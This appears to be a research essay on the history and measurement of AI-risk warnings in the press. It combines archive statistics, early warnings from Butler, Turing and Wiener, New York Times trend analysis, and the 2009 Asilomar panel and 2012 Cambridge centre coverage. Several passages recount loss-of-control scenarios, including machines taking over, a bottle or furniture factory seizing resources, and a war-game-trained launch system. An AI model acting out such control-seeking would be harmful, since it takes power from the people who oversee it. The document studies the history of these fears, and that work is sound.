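Suppose that, from 1950 on, journalists use a phrase in one article in a million. An archive of 50,000 articles a year would contain such an article once every 20 years on average, so a researcher searching that archive might date the phrase to 1970. With an archive of 500,000 articles a year, the average would be once every two years, and the researcher might date the phrase to 1952.

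These waits are averages. The small archive has a 37% chance of producing no hits in 20 years and a 5% chance of producing none in 60. Scanning errors lengthen the wait. If the software recognises the phrase only 64% of the time, as in the earlier example of "artificial intelligence", the average wait in the small archive rises from 20 years to 31.

The formula also assumes that mentions are independent, but newspaper articles tend to come in bursts. One book or speech can prompt five reports in a week, followed by none for years. If mentions always came in groups of five, the chance of finding nothing in the small archive for 20 years would be 82% instead of 37%. A long gap between mentions is therefore weaker evidence than the formula would imply.

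### The phrase "existential risk"

On 8 June 2023, Brigitte Nerlich searched the Nexis database for articles containing "existential risk" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence" (*Artificial intelligence and existential risk*, 2023). She found over 2,000 in English-language news since 2005, about 200 of them in British newspapers. The first British article appeared in the Daily Telegraph on 23 October 2007.

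Nerlich gives her query without brackets, so the database could have returned every article containing "artificial intelligence". It evidently did not, because Crépel and Cardon's broad query, which covered only 47 sources, found many times more articles than hers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the term "existential risk" in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* in 2002, and his list of such risks included a badly programmed superintelligence. British newspapers took over five more years to print the phrase in an article that mentioned AI. That article was about a BBC television series presented by the physicist Michio Kaku, and it was hardly a warning. Its headline began "We will have the power of the gods", and the passage Nerlich quotes is about the coming mastery of nature. Bostrom was a guest on the series, which may be why the article included the phrase.

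Suppose the British papers in Nexis carried 500,000 articles a year. By the formula, if one in a million had used the phrase about AI, the chance of finding none during the gap of five and a half years would be about 6%. At one in ten million, it would be 76%. So the gap suggests that the phrase was very rare in British newspapers, but it can't show that nobody in Britain was discussing the danger.

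Regular coverage came later still. Nerlich credits a new Cambridge research centre with bringing the phrase to media attention in 2012, and sees a real increase in English-language coverage from around 2017. The caption of her chart dates the increase to after 2018, so such dates can be uncertain even when the data are available.

Nerlich stresses that the debate is much older than the first article she found. Her search could find warnings from before Bostrom's paper only if they happened to use the words "existential risk". It also misses later articles that speak of "extinction" or "the end of humanity" instead, and warnings about jobs or weapons that nobody described as existential. Some hits may be irrelevant, since a columnist can call AI an existential risk to a newspaper or a law firm. The search is useful as a history of one phrase, but 2007 is at least 58 years too late as the date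 the worry reached Britain.

### "Artificial intelligence" in the Times abstracts

A second example is Fast and Horvitz's search of New York Times abstracts, which found no mention of AI between 1956 and 1976. This does not show that the newspaper ignored the subject in those years.

But suppose that only one in twenty Times articles that mentioned AI also mentioned it in the abstract. If the Times had printed 20 articles mentioning AI before 1977, there would be a 36% chance that none of their abstracts mentioned it. With 60 articles, the chance would still be about 5%. The abstracts are therefore consistent with the Times mentioning AI in one article a year or in none.

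The first worry about jobs that Fast and Horvitz found in the abstracts dates from the early 1980s, about thirty years after Wiener raised it in a Brooklyn Daily Eagle story of August 1950. The story, reprinted by the blog Afflictor, opens with the line "If Russia doesn't ruin us the robots will". Wiener predicted that robot factories would take over all routine production, and said that if the country misused the new machines, the depression of the 1930s would look like a "pleasant joke". He expected the machines to become established in ten or twenty years, or in less than five if there was a war with Russia.

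By the early 1960s, automation was an established public issue. In a February 1964 interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a reporter asked Wiener whether future machines would take many more jobs. Wiener answered, "They will," and the reporter replied that this would sharpen "a problem that already exists". The historian Charles Yood devoted a lecture to fears of technological unemployment between 1945 and 1965. McCarty calls the lecture valuable in *An unpublished study of early reactions to computing*.

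This argument is missing from the abstracts mainly because Fast and Horvitz looked for AI and robots, not for "automation". In the 247 abstracts about robots, the robots were mostly missiles in the 1950s and mostly spacecraft in the 1960s and 1970s. The worry about jobs first appeared under the newer name in an abstract from the early 1980s.

### Machines taking control

Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in the Christchurch newspaper The Press on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He argued that people improve machines much as natural selection improves animals, and that machines would one day be able to regulate themselves, which would do for them what intellect does for people. Humans would become "the inferior race", and machines would keep them as we keep dogs and horses, probably treating them kindly. He still called for "war to the death" against every machine,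 and added that if this was impossible, it proved that people were already enslaved.

It is hard to tell how much of this Butler meant. In the letter, he also considers the prospect of "a fertile union between two steam engines". Two years later, according to Taylor and Dorin, he took the opposite view in the same newspaper, presenting machines as extensions of the human body that could help people evolve. He returned to the danger in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, describing machines that live off people like parasites while human bodies waste away. The 1863 letter would count as a warning under a codebook based only on what a text states, but might be excluded if warnings had to be sincere.

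Butler's idea spread. Charles Darwin's papers include a printed copy of his letter, and George Eliot took up the theme in an 1879 essay in which machines evolve and people lose their work and then their faculties. Others had similar ideas but did not publish them. In about 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, described to a Cambridge debating club a machine that could learn, reproduce and evolve. His paper was not a warning, but it remained unpublished until 1994, which shows how long a private text can stay hidden.

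In June 1949, The Times of London asked the mathematician Alan Turing to reply to a lecture in which the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had argued against the possibility of thinking machines. Turing said he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of human thought and "eventually compete on equal terms". *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) describes a letter the paper printed on 14 June from Illtyd Trethowan, a Benedictine monk, who urged responsible scientists to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme. He wrote that even materialists would have to guard themselves "against the possible hostility of the machines". A search for "artificial intelligence" would not find this letter, but a search for "mechanical brain" probably would.

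Turing went further on BBC radio. In *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951), broadcast on 15 May and repeated on 3 July, he told listeners that a thinking machine might think better than we do. He considered this danger "remote but not astronomically remote". He gave his other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on a discussion programme made in Manchester. In it he said we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. King's College, Cambridge, holds the typescripts of this talk and dates them only to about 1951.

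Scholars disagree about whether Turing's two radio talks were warnings. Jack Copeland, who included both in a 2004 collection of Turing's work, called the passages on machines taking over "comic-strip stuff". Gonçalves thinks that Turing believed such machines were possible and was using satire to make a serious point, mocking intellectuals who feared for their own status. Turing was certainly not asking anyone to stop work on such machines, but he used the word "danger" and expected people to lose control, so both talks would count as warnings under most codebooks. Finding the talks is harder than classifying them, because a newspaper archive covers a radio talk only if a journalist wrote about the programme.

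Wiener gave the most developed early argument about control in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener 1960), a Chicago lecture of 27 December 1959 that *Science* published on 6 May 1960. His main evidence was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy by studying past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He argued that such a machine may do things its maker did not foresee, and may also act so fast that people might not know they should switch it off until it was too late. Wiener concluded that we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we really want. His example was a factory programmed to make as many bottles as possible, which could bankrupt its owner with unsold stock.

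Newspapers covered the lecture and the response to it. Freethink reproduces one clipping headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil" and another from 1960 in which IBM's experts say that electronic brains are no threat. IBM's Arthur Samuel replied to Wiener that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will of its own. This exchange is some evidence against the theory that computer companies spread the fear to sell their products, at least in the early years, because the leading computer company told the public in 1960 not to worry.

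Freethink's description of the 1949 essay includes a warning about war machines that closely matches a sentence in the 1960 article, so a reader could date that warning eleven years too early.

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote about an "ultraintelligent machine" in 1965, but his paper formally came out in 1966, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Good thought that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. His paper appeared in a series for computer specialists. Many more people heard of the idea after 1993, when the writer Vernor Vinge popularised it in an article about a coming "technological singularity".

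Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, addressed a much larger audience with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which *Wired* magazine published in April 2000. He feared that robots, engineered organisms and tiny machines that could copy themselves might together put humanity in danger. The article warned of extinction two years before Bostrom published the term "existential risk", so Nerlich's search could not have found it.

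### Jobs and human judgement

*The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949), the essay that the Times failed to print that year, was also about work. Wiener predicted factories with almost no employees, where a routine worker would not be "worth hiring at any price". He expected "an industrial revolution of unmitigated cruelty" if employers kept valuing people as they did then. He published similar warnings the following year in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, the book that the Brooklyn Daily Eagle reported on.

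The fear extended beyond factory workers. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Turing and Wiener emphasised that machines might make people unnecessary in most white-collar jobs, while the founders of AI did not. A history of job warnings that started with the founders' first workshop in 1956 would therefore start too late.

Wiener also worried that people would use the machines against each other. *The History of Digital Ethics* (Müller 2022) quotes a passage from the 1950 book about a group of people using machines to increase their control over everyone else. Müller also cites a related concern from the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, who asked in 1968 how individuals could stay free from "the control of anonymous powers" in a world transformed by computers.

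Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, made a different objection in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. He saw no limit in principle to how intelligent a computer could become, but argued that people should keep making some decisions however capable computers were. He was warning that people would give up their judgement voluntarily, not that machines would seize power, so a codebook built around extinction would exclude his warning. He had seen this temptation himself when users confided in ELIZA, his simple program that imitated a psychotherapist.

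Weizenbaum's criticism reached general readers. Time magazine's essay *The Mind in the Machine* discusses it, and he argued with two promoters of AI, Feigenbaum and McCorduck, in the New York Review of Books. Neither side was very polite, and the pair complained that he had compared them with Goebbels and Stalin. Time dates ELIZA to 1968, two years after Weizenbaum described it in print, which is another reason to consult the original text.

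### Weapons

Wiener's 1960 article already contains the main argument against letting a learning machine decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because gathering enough experience from real nuclear wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country. Wiener repeated this argument to U.S. News & World Report in 1964, when he called the tendency to program machines in this way "top-level foolishness".

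Kreitner (2025), in *A Warning From the Past About the Dangers of AI*, searched the archive of the American political magazine *The Nation* and found two articles about military AI. In 1983, Stan Norris described plans for robot soldiers and for computers that would form hypotheses for the CIA, and warned that new weapons technology was "adding to the danger of war by miscalculation". In February 1985, Paul Edwards criticised a military research programme that he thought would put part of the nuclear trigger "in the ghostly hands of a machine", arguing that programmers can never anticipate every situation.

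In the *Nation*, the concept of AI dates from 1958 and the warning about its military use from 1983. The introduction to Kreitner's article puts both in 1958, saying that the magazine's writers had been grappling with "artificial brains", particularly in military hands, since then. But the 1958 text is a review of a book by the mathematician John von Neumann, and the reviewer said only that such brains "may eventually transform our culture". Kreitner notes that the reviewer did not mention von Neumann's military connections.

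The 25-year gap between them does not show that the magazine's readers were unconcerned. If *The Nation* printed 1,000 articles a year and one in 10,000 was about military AI, such an article would appear once every ten years on average, and a 25-year period would have an 8% chance of containing none.

### Which warnings reached the public

The table sorts the main warnings by the harm they describe and gives their separate dates.

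| Harm | Warning | Written | First published | General press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Butler, letter to The Press | By June 1863 | 13 June 1863 | Yes, a newspaper published it |
| Loss of control and jobs | Wiener, "The Machine Age" | 1949 | 2013, in excerpts | Not until 2013 |
| Jobs and misuse of power | Wiener, *The Human Use of Human Beings* | By August 1950 | 21 August 1950 | Yes, from 18 August 1950 |
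| Loss of control | Turing, two radio talks | About 1951 | Broadcast in 1951 | BBC radio; The Times had printed a related exchange in 1949 |
| Loss of control and war | Wiener, Chicago lecture | By December 1959 | May 1960 | Yes, around 1960 |
| Loss of control | Good, paper on ultraintelligent machines | 1965 | 1966 | Mostly became known later |
| Loss of human judgement | Weizenbaum, *Computer Power and Human Reason* | By 1976 | 1976 | Yes, in magazines |
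| War | Norris and Edwards, articles in *The Nation* | By 1983 and 1985 | 1983 and 1985 | Yes, in a political magazine |
| Extinction | Joy, article in *Wired* | By April 2000 | April 2000 | Yes, in a technology magazine |

A warning's fame today is a poor guide to how many people heard it at the time. Good's paper is now a standard reference, but a newspaper reader in 1966 was much more likely to have heard of Wiener. People who compile lists of early warnings look for texts that resemble today's arguments, so they tend to pass over texts such as a monk's letter to The Times. Several entries in *Timeline of AI safety* are there partly because in 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on the danger, listed them as forerunners of its own work. The *Timeline* describes the period before 1950 as "fictional portrayals only", although it includes Butler's letter.

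These dates show that the main fears are old and that newspapers printed some of them early, but they are weak evidence that the warnings were continuous. Between Butler's letters of the 1860s and the exchange in The Times in 1949, most of the examples that Taylor and Dorin discuss are fiction, including Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots made to replace human workers revolt. From 1949 to 1964, Wiener alone supplied the American press with warnings about control, jobs and nuclear war, so the record for those years depends heavily on his willingness to talk to reporters. He died in March 1964, less than a month after his interview appeared in U.S. News & World Report.

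## From counts to a trend: the New York Times, 1986 to 2016

Dated warnings can show that a fear is old, but to find out whether it became more common, a researcher needs a count for every year and a total to divide it by. The answer depends on which total the researcher chooses.

### Three answers from the same counts

Suppose a newspaper publishes 100,000 articles in one year, including 100 about AI, five of which warn of danger. Some years later it publishes 80,000 articles, including 400 about AI, 20 of which warn of danger.

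| | First year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All articles | 100,000 | 80,000 | down by a fifth |
| AI articles | 100 | 400 | fourfold |
| Danger articles | 5 | 20 | fourfold |
| AI share of all articles | 0.1% | 0.5% | fivefold |
| Danger share of AI articles | 5% | 5% | none |
| Danger share of all articles | 0.005% | 0.025% | fivefold |

The number of warnings rises fourfold. Their share of all articles rises fivefold, because the newspaper has also shrunk, and their share of AI articles does not rise at all. The three shares fit together in a simple identity:

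danger share of all articles = AI share of all articles × danger share of AI articles

In the first year, articles about AI dangers are 0.1% × 5% = 0.005% of all articles, and in the later year they are 0.5% × 5% = 0.025%. Growth factors multiply in the same way. The AI share grew by a factor of five and the danger share of AI articles stayed at 5%, a factor of one, so the whole rise came from the newspaper writing more about AI.

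The identity holds only if every danger article is also an AI article. If the codebook accepts warnings about "computers" or "automation", the researcher also has to count all the other articles about computers and automation.

The share of all articles that warn about AI is the better guide to how often a regular reader came across a warning, so it is the relevant measure for the claim that the public heard little about AI dangers before 2022. For the claim that journalists turned against AI, the share of AI articles that contain a warning is more relevant because it better reflects how much alarm there was in coverage of AI.

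With an automated count, it is easy to mistake growth in AI coverage for growth in concern about AI. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) reports that AI-risk articles rose from 0.31% of all Wall Street Journal articles in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, about a 25-fold increase. An article counted if it contained at least one of 33 AI terms and at least one of 139 risk words, such as "fear", "threat" or "crisis". Business reporters often use such words. If 60% of the Journal's AI articles contained a risk word in both years, then AI articles grew from about 0.5% to 12.8% of all its articles, and the entire 25-fold rise came from growth in AI coverage.

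Shen knew that the two word lists let in irrelevant articles. After a program sorted the articles into 18 topics, Shen read the 20 most typical articles in each. In four topics, at most three of the 20 discussed harm from AI. Shen dropped those topics from the later analysis, but the 7.70% figure still includes them.

### How much a small count can vary

The number of danger articles a newspaper publishes can change by chance from one year to the next, even if its journalists are equally worried in both years. A count of five could therefore be unusually high or low for that level of worry, even if the researcher found every article. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate.

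For a year with five articles, the 95% interval for the underlying yearly rate is 1.6 to 11.7. The McGill University handout *Confidence limits for the expectation of a Poisson random variable* explains where such limits come from. At a rate of 1.6, a year with five or more articles would happen 2.5% of the time, and at a rate of 11.7, a year with five or fewer would be just as rare. For a year with 20 articles, the interval is 12.2 to 30.9.

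These two intervals don't overlap, so chance probably doesn't explain the rise from five to 20. The size of the rise is much less certain. An exact calculation puts it anywhere from 1.5-fold to nearly 14-fold. The flat line in the example is equally uncertain. The danger share of AI articles was 5% in both years, but the underlying share could have fallen by almost two-thirds or more than tripled.

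The uncertainty is even larger because articles come in bursts after a speech or a book, and an archive may hold the same agency story under several headlines. If warnings always came in groups of five, the five articles would represent one event and the 20 articles four. The Poisson interval for one event is 0.03 to 5.6, or about zero to 28 articles. For four events it is 1.1 to 10.2, or about five to 51 articles. These intervals overlap from about five to 28 articles, so the fourfold rise could easily be luck.

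Merging copies of a story removes part of the problem. To estimate the rest, the researcher can check how much the counts vary across years when little seems to be changing. In a Poisson series, the variance is about equal to the average. If the variance is five times the average, the margin of error should be about 2.2 times as wide (the square root of five). Labelling mistakes add further uncertainty.

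### Testing for a break

People who date the fear of AI to a particular year are claiming that the series has a break, or change point. In the classic test for a break, the Chow test, the researcher splits the data at the supposed date and checks whether the two parts differ by more than chance would explain (Hansen 1992).

For a series of yearly shares, the simplest version compares averages. Let *S* be the sum of squared distances from the average of the whole series, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be the same sums for the years before and after the split, each measured from its own average. With *n* years, the test statistic is

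F = (*S* − *S*₁ − *S*₂) / ((*S*₁ + *S*₂) / (*n* − 2))

Suppose the danger share of AI articles is 3%, 1%, 4%, 2% and 5% in the first five years, and 4%, 6%, 3%, 7% and 5% in the next five. The averages are 3% and 5%. *S* is 30, while *S*₁ and *S*₂ are 10 each, so F is 10/2.5, or 4. This is below the conventional threshold of 5.3 for ten years of data, so the test does not find a break, even though the average has risen by two-thirds.

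That threshold is valid only if the researcher picked the dividing year without looking at the data. Even random data has a largest jump somewhere, and a test at that point will often find a false break. Hansen gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists believed it had slowed growth because they had seen growth slow afterwards, so they could not use the same figures for a conventional test of whether it had. November 2022 has the same problem as a break date for AI warnings, because people choose it from memory of the surge that followed.

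A sounder procedure is to calculate the statistic for every candidate year, take the largest, and compare it with a higher threshold that allows for the search. Casini and Perron (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, trace this procedure to Richard Quandt in 1960 and its general treatment to Donald Andrews in 1993. In a long series where only the average can change, the threshold rises from 3.84 to about 8.7.

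That figure applies if the candidate breaks come from the middle 70% of the series. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out the first and last 15%, because a break too close to either end is estimated from very few observations and can mislead. For yearly data from 1986 to 2015, that leaves roughly 1990 to 2010, which just includes a jump in 2009 but excludes one in 2014.

The test can also produce a high F when growth is steady. If the shares were 1%, 2%, 3% and so on up to 10%, there would be no jump, yet splitting them in the middle gives an F of 25. To tell a jump from a gradual rise, the researcher has to include a trend in the model and test whether adding a break improves the fit.

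A large break can also hide an earlier, smaller one. According to Casini and Perron, if a series has several breaks and the researcher allows for only one, the estimated date tends towards the break that explains the most variation. A series from 1986 to 2026 might therefore show a single break around the launch of ChatGPT even if coverage had already jumped in 2009. Searching for a second break after allowing for the first usually solves this, but not when the breaks are in a linear trend.

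Reading a chart by eye can lead to the same mistake. Shen describes the share of AI-risk articles in the Wall Street Journal as low before 2016. On a chart that reaches 7.70%, a sixfold rise from 0.05% to 0.31% would look almost flat.

### What Fast and Horvitz measured

Fast and Horvitz searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016. Three crowd workers labeled each of the more than 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots.

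The workers rated each paragraph from one to five for its relevance to AI and for its optimism about AI's future. They then ticked any of eight hopes and seven concerns that the paragraph expressed. Fast and Horvitz kept the paragraphs with an average relevance above three and grouped them by article and year. They counted an article as optimistic if its average optimism rating was above three and as pessimistic if it was below three.

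They measured AI's prominence by dividing the number of AI articles by the number of all articles the Times published that year. They measured each hope and concern by dividing the number of articles expressing it by the number of AI articles. The study therefore contains both terms on the right-hand side of the identity, but it doesn't report their product, the share of all Times articles that expressed a given concern.

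AI coverage in the Times fell with the start of the AI winter in 1987 and reached its lowest level in 1995. It rose sharply from late 2009. Fast and Horvitz say the cause is unclear, but point to the revival of neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting of AI researchers. Their study gives no figure for the rise, but Fast wrote in a summary on the technology site HackerNoon that AI articles made up more than four times as large a share of the newspaper in 2016 as in 2009.

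They seem to have found the 2009 turning point by looking at the graph, since they report no change-point test, and "late 2009" is more precise than yearly totals allow. The rise itself is better supported than its exact starting date, because a sharp rise that continues for six years is much harder to dismiss as noise than a single high year.

Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by about two or three to one over the thirty years, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. If that ratio held steady while AI's share of the paper grew fourfold over the same years, pessimistic articles about AI also grew about fourfold as a share of everything the Times printed. If the ratio instead fell from three-to-one to two-to-one, their share grew a little over fivefold, and if it rose from two-to-one to three-to-one, about threefold. Pessimism includes disappointment as well as fear, so this is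 not quite a measure of warnings.

Fast and Horvitz found more optimism than pessimism throughout the period, whereas the coverage that Cools and colleagues studied leaned dystopian until the end of the 1990s. The results probably differ because Cools and colleagues also searched for "automation", which brings in many articles about lost jobs, and counted coverage of machines' shortcomings as dystopian.

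Specific concerns changed more than the overall mood. The share of AI articles that raised concerns about loss of control more than tripled from its 1980s level. Worries about ethics also became more common, and worries about jobs increased sharply while hopes that AI would make work easier declined. Complaints about slow progress peaked in 1988 and then became rarer, despite a late uptick, and hopes for healthcare and education increased. These last two changes may explain how the balance between optimism and pessimism stayed steady while fears of harm grew.

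The HackerNoon summary contrasted the public's growing fear with the views of experts who had become more sceptical about rapid progress, and warned that the gap could lead to "poorly considered regulations". So at least one AI researcher was already describing the growth of public fear as a problem about six years before ChatGPT.

### How large was the newspaper?

The fourfold rise depends on the total number of Times articles in 2009 and 2016, and problems in the records make those totals less reliable. *Below the Fold*, an online dashboard that uses the paper's Archive API to cover everything since 2000, lists several of these problems. Blog posts reached nearly 56% of all indexed items in 2009, then declined as the Times closed its blogs. The API also listed many articles two or three times, and the dashboard removes about 62,000 duplicates, mostly from 2006, 2008 and 2009. In January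 2007, many letters, briefs and calendar listings vanished from the index, which raised the median length of an article from about 550 words to 660.

Fast and Horvitz also obtained their list of articles from a Times API, and they do not mention removing duplicates or treating blogs separately. Their total for 2009, the baseline year, may therefore be inflated. If few of the extra items mentioned AI, the AI share for 2009 is too low and the rise since then looks too steep.

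In 2016, the Times published about 150 articles a day from Monday to Saturday, 250 on Sundays and 65 blog posts a day, according to Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. Blog posts were then about 28% of the total, half their share in 2009. If none of the AI articles in either year were blog posts, a rough calculation suggests that leaving blogs out of both totals would reduce the fourfold rise to about 2.5-fold, which is still substantial. The real correction is probably smaller, because the Times's technology blog, Bits, must have mentioned AI fairly often.

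Other sources also suggest that the total grew around that time. *The New York Times Annotated Corpus* contains over 1.8 million articles, excluding wire stories, from January 1987 to June 2007, or about 88,000 a year. Subtracting these from the 3 million leaves about 1.2 million for the remaining ten years of the study, or 120,000 a year. Wire stories presumably account for some of the difference, but blogs and duplicates probably account for much of it.

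Political scientists have dealt with this problem before. The Policy Agendas Project, which tracks public issues over many decades, codes entries from the printed index of the Times. The Maxwell School's *New York Times IndexWeights* list each year's page count for that index and the estimated number of articles per page, so that researchers can correct for changes in the paper's size and format. A study of AI warnings could make a similar correction by excluding blogs and articles below a fixed length from both the numerator and the denominator.

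The year 2016 is also a weak endpoint, because the data stop in May. Those five months include March, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and AI was in the news for weeks. A full year might have given a lower share.

### How firm is the rise in fears of losing control?

The threefold rise is based on much smaller numbers. The 231 mentions of loss of control amount to about 7.6 a year, and Fast and Horvitz don't say how many fell in the 1980s, which their data cover only from 1986 to 1989. If those four years contained ten such articles among 500 about AI, and a recent four-year period contained 60 among 1,000, the share would have tripled from 2% to 6%, but the 95% interval for the increase would run from about 1.5-fold to 6.5-fold. Clustering would widen it further. With so few mentions, a single reporter interested in the subject could noticeably shift the result.

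The one-vote rule lets in false positives, but they would exaggerate the growth only if they became more common over time, for example because recent paragraphs were harder to judge.

Film coverage may account for some of the growth. The instructions defined loss of control partly through fictional examples, including the 2015 film *Ex Machina*, and Fast and Horvitz found that mentions of AI in fiction became more common. Excluding reviews from the count would show how large this effect is.

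They also tracked sixteen themes. If none had really changed, and each had a 5% chance of showing a significant trend by luck, there would be a 56% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁶) that at least one did. In the HackerNoon summary, Fast calls the rise in fear of losing control "perhaps our most surprising finding", but singling out the most surprising of sixteen trends has the same problem as picking the steepest year on a chart. However, worries about ethics and jobs also rose, and a check of Reddit posts found a similar trend for loss of control from 2010 to 2015. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation, although the three worries are related and the same articles may express more than one.

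A search limited to "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "robot" missed warnings about "expert systems" in the 1980s and "algorithms" in the 2010s. These omissions could bias the trend in either direction, and nobody has measured which was larger. One newspaper also can't represent the whole press. The Times is a national paper with specialist technology reporters, so it may have picked up computer scientists' worries earlier than a local paper or a tabloid did.

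### Why the two figures do not multiply

The identity requires both factors to cover the same years. The fourfold rise in AI coverage is measured from 2009 and the threefold rise in fear of losing control from the 1980s, so multiplying them does not show that such warnings became twelve times as common in the Times.

The missing number is how much of the newspaper AI took up in the 1980s compared with 2009. The table shows what different values would imply, assuming that the rises are exactly fourfold and threefold and that the threefold rise also ends in 2016.

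| AI share of all articles in the 1980s | Rise in AI share, 1980s to 2016 | Rise in loss-of-control share of all articles, 1980s to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the 2009 share | eightfold | 24-fold |
| Same as in 2009 | fourfold | twelvefold |
| Twice the 2009 share | twofold | sixfold |

If the comparison starts in 2009 instead, the missing figure is how much loss of control's share of AI articles had already risen by then. If it had doubled, only a 1.5-fold rise remained, and the combined increase from 2009 to 2016 would be sixfold. If it had not risen at all, the combined increase would be twelvefold.

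Anyone can replace these guesses with real numbers using the study's data, which Microsoft, where Horvitz works, offers for download as *Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Multiplying the two shares year by year would give the loss-of-control share of all Times articles from 1986 onwards. Testing every candidate year could then show whether 2009 was the turning point.

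## What was said and printed from 2009 to 2014

In July 2009, the New York Times ran a front-page story about scientists who worried that machines might outsmart people. Fast and Horvitz found that the newspaper's AI coverage began rising sharply a few months later, and they mention the story as one possible cause. Horvitz had organised the meeting described in the story, so he was partly studying the effects of his own work. The story appeared 13 years before ChatGPT, but we can't tell from one story whether such warnings were common.

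### A front-page story about a sceptical panel

In 2008 Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), convened a panel of leading AI researchers to discuss the field's long-term future. The AAAI said one reason for the study was "anxieties about AI" among scientists and the public. The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. Several members presented its conclusions on 15 July at IJCAI (2009), a large AI conference. Ten days later, The New York Times published John Markoff's *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009).

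Markoff began by reporting that researchers "impressed and alarmed" by progress in AI were debating whether to limit work that might lead to a loss of human control. They agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would. They discussed threats to jobs from self-driving cars and software assistants, and asked what a criminal could do with a program that imitated a human voice. But Markoff wrote that they "generally discounted" the possibility of highly centralised superintelligences.

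The panel's own account was much calmer. Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in an interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, that the panelists were sceptical overall about large-scale loss of control and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One group of panelists suggested telling people outside the field how unlikely such outcomes were. The panel still wanted more research on how to check the behaviour of complex systems and on how criminals and hostile governments might misuse AI.

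The two accounts also differ on why the panel met at Asilomar. Markoff wrote that the organisers had deliberately evoked the 1975 meeting. Horvitz and Selman acknowledged the symbolism but said they had chosen Asilomar mainly because it was "simply a fabulous place" to reflect. They added that the biologists had faced an urgent problem, while AI researchers called their field's progress somewhat disappointing.

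A coder who saw only Markoff's headline would count the story as a warning about loss of control, but one who read only the interim report would count the report as mostly reassuring on that subject. The panel was not unanimous. One member, David McAllester, told the computer scientist who wrote the blog post *The Singularity* (2009) that computers might outthink people within a couple of decades and definitely would eventually. The blogger thought Markoff's story read "a bit like a bad science fiction story". On the technology site Slashdot, a post about the story by Strudelkugel, also titled *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man*, drew 652 comments.

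The interim report is also a rare statement from the time that public concern was rising. According to Horvitz and Selman, some panelists saw concern "growing among the general population", and Horvitz told Markoff that the AAAI had to respond to "the rising voice of the technorati". About five years later, in a set of slides called *Intelligence Explosion*, Selman recalled that the warnings had come from outside AI and that the panel had found them too alarmist. These are researchers' impressions of other people, not based on a poll or count. But they fit badly with the theory that the AI industry invented the fear, because a Microsoft researcher and his colleagues were mostly trying to calm it.

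### The Cambridge centre and its "Terminator" headlines

In August 2011, Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype, told a conference in Copenhagen that once people built an AI superior to humans, AIs would wipe us out. A blogger who heard him described the talk the next day in *Will AI cause the extinction of humans?* (2011). The philosopher Huw Price shared a taxi with Tallinn on that trip. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen* (2013), a New York Times article, Price recalled that Tallinn thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as from heart disease or cancer. Price introduced him to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge.

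In his article, Price took the worry seriously because people dominate their environment through their intelligence, and machines may one day surpass it. Human intelligence evolved under tight constraints, such as the width of the birth canal and the food available to run a brain, and has stayed about the same for many thousands of years. Machines have different constraints, so they may one day do what brains do much faster and better. Price saw no compelling reason to be confident that people would come through that change in reasonable shape.

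Price argued that a machine could take control of the environment even if, as some critics say, computers will never write philosophy or appreciate beauty. He imagined an automated furniture factory that raises its output by seizing resources people need to survive, a more drastic version of the bottle factory in Wiener's 1959 lecture. But Price had not yet seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi.

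The general press returned to the subject in 2012. In March, The Atlantic published *Human Extinction* (2012), an interview in which Bostrom named machine intelligence among the technologies behind the biggest existential risks. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012) appeared in August and compared AI to a suspicious package. Cambridge had announced the centre in April, but most of the coverage came in the last week of November. A member of the forum LessWrong who had only just heard of the centre collected two days of that coverage, including articles from the BBC and the Register, in *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012).

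The Associated Press report *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (Hui, 2012) quoted Price's fear of machines that are "not malicious" but have interests that "don't include us". Price admitted that people tended to regard the concern as "flakey" and said the founders wanted to push it forward in "the respectable scientific community".

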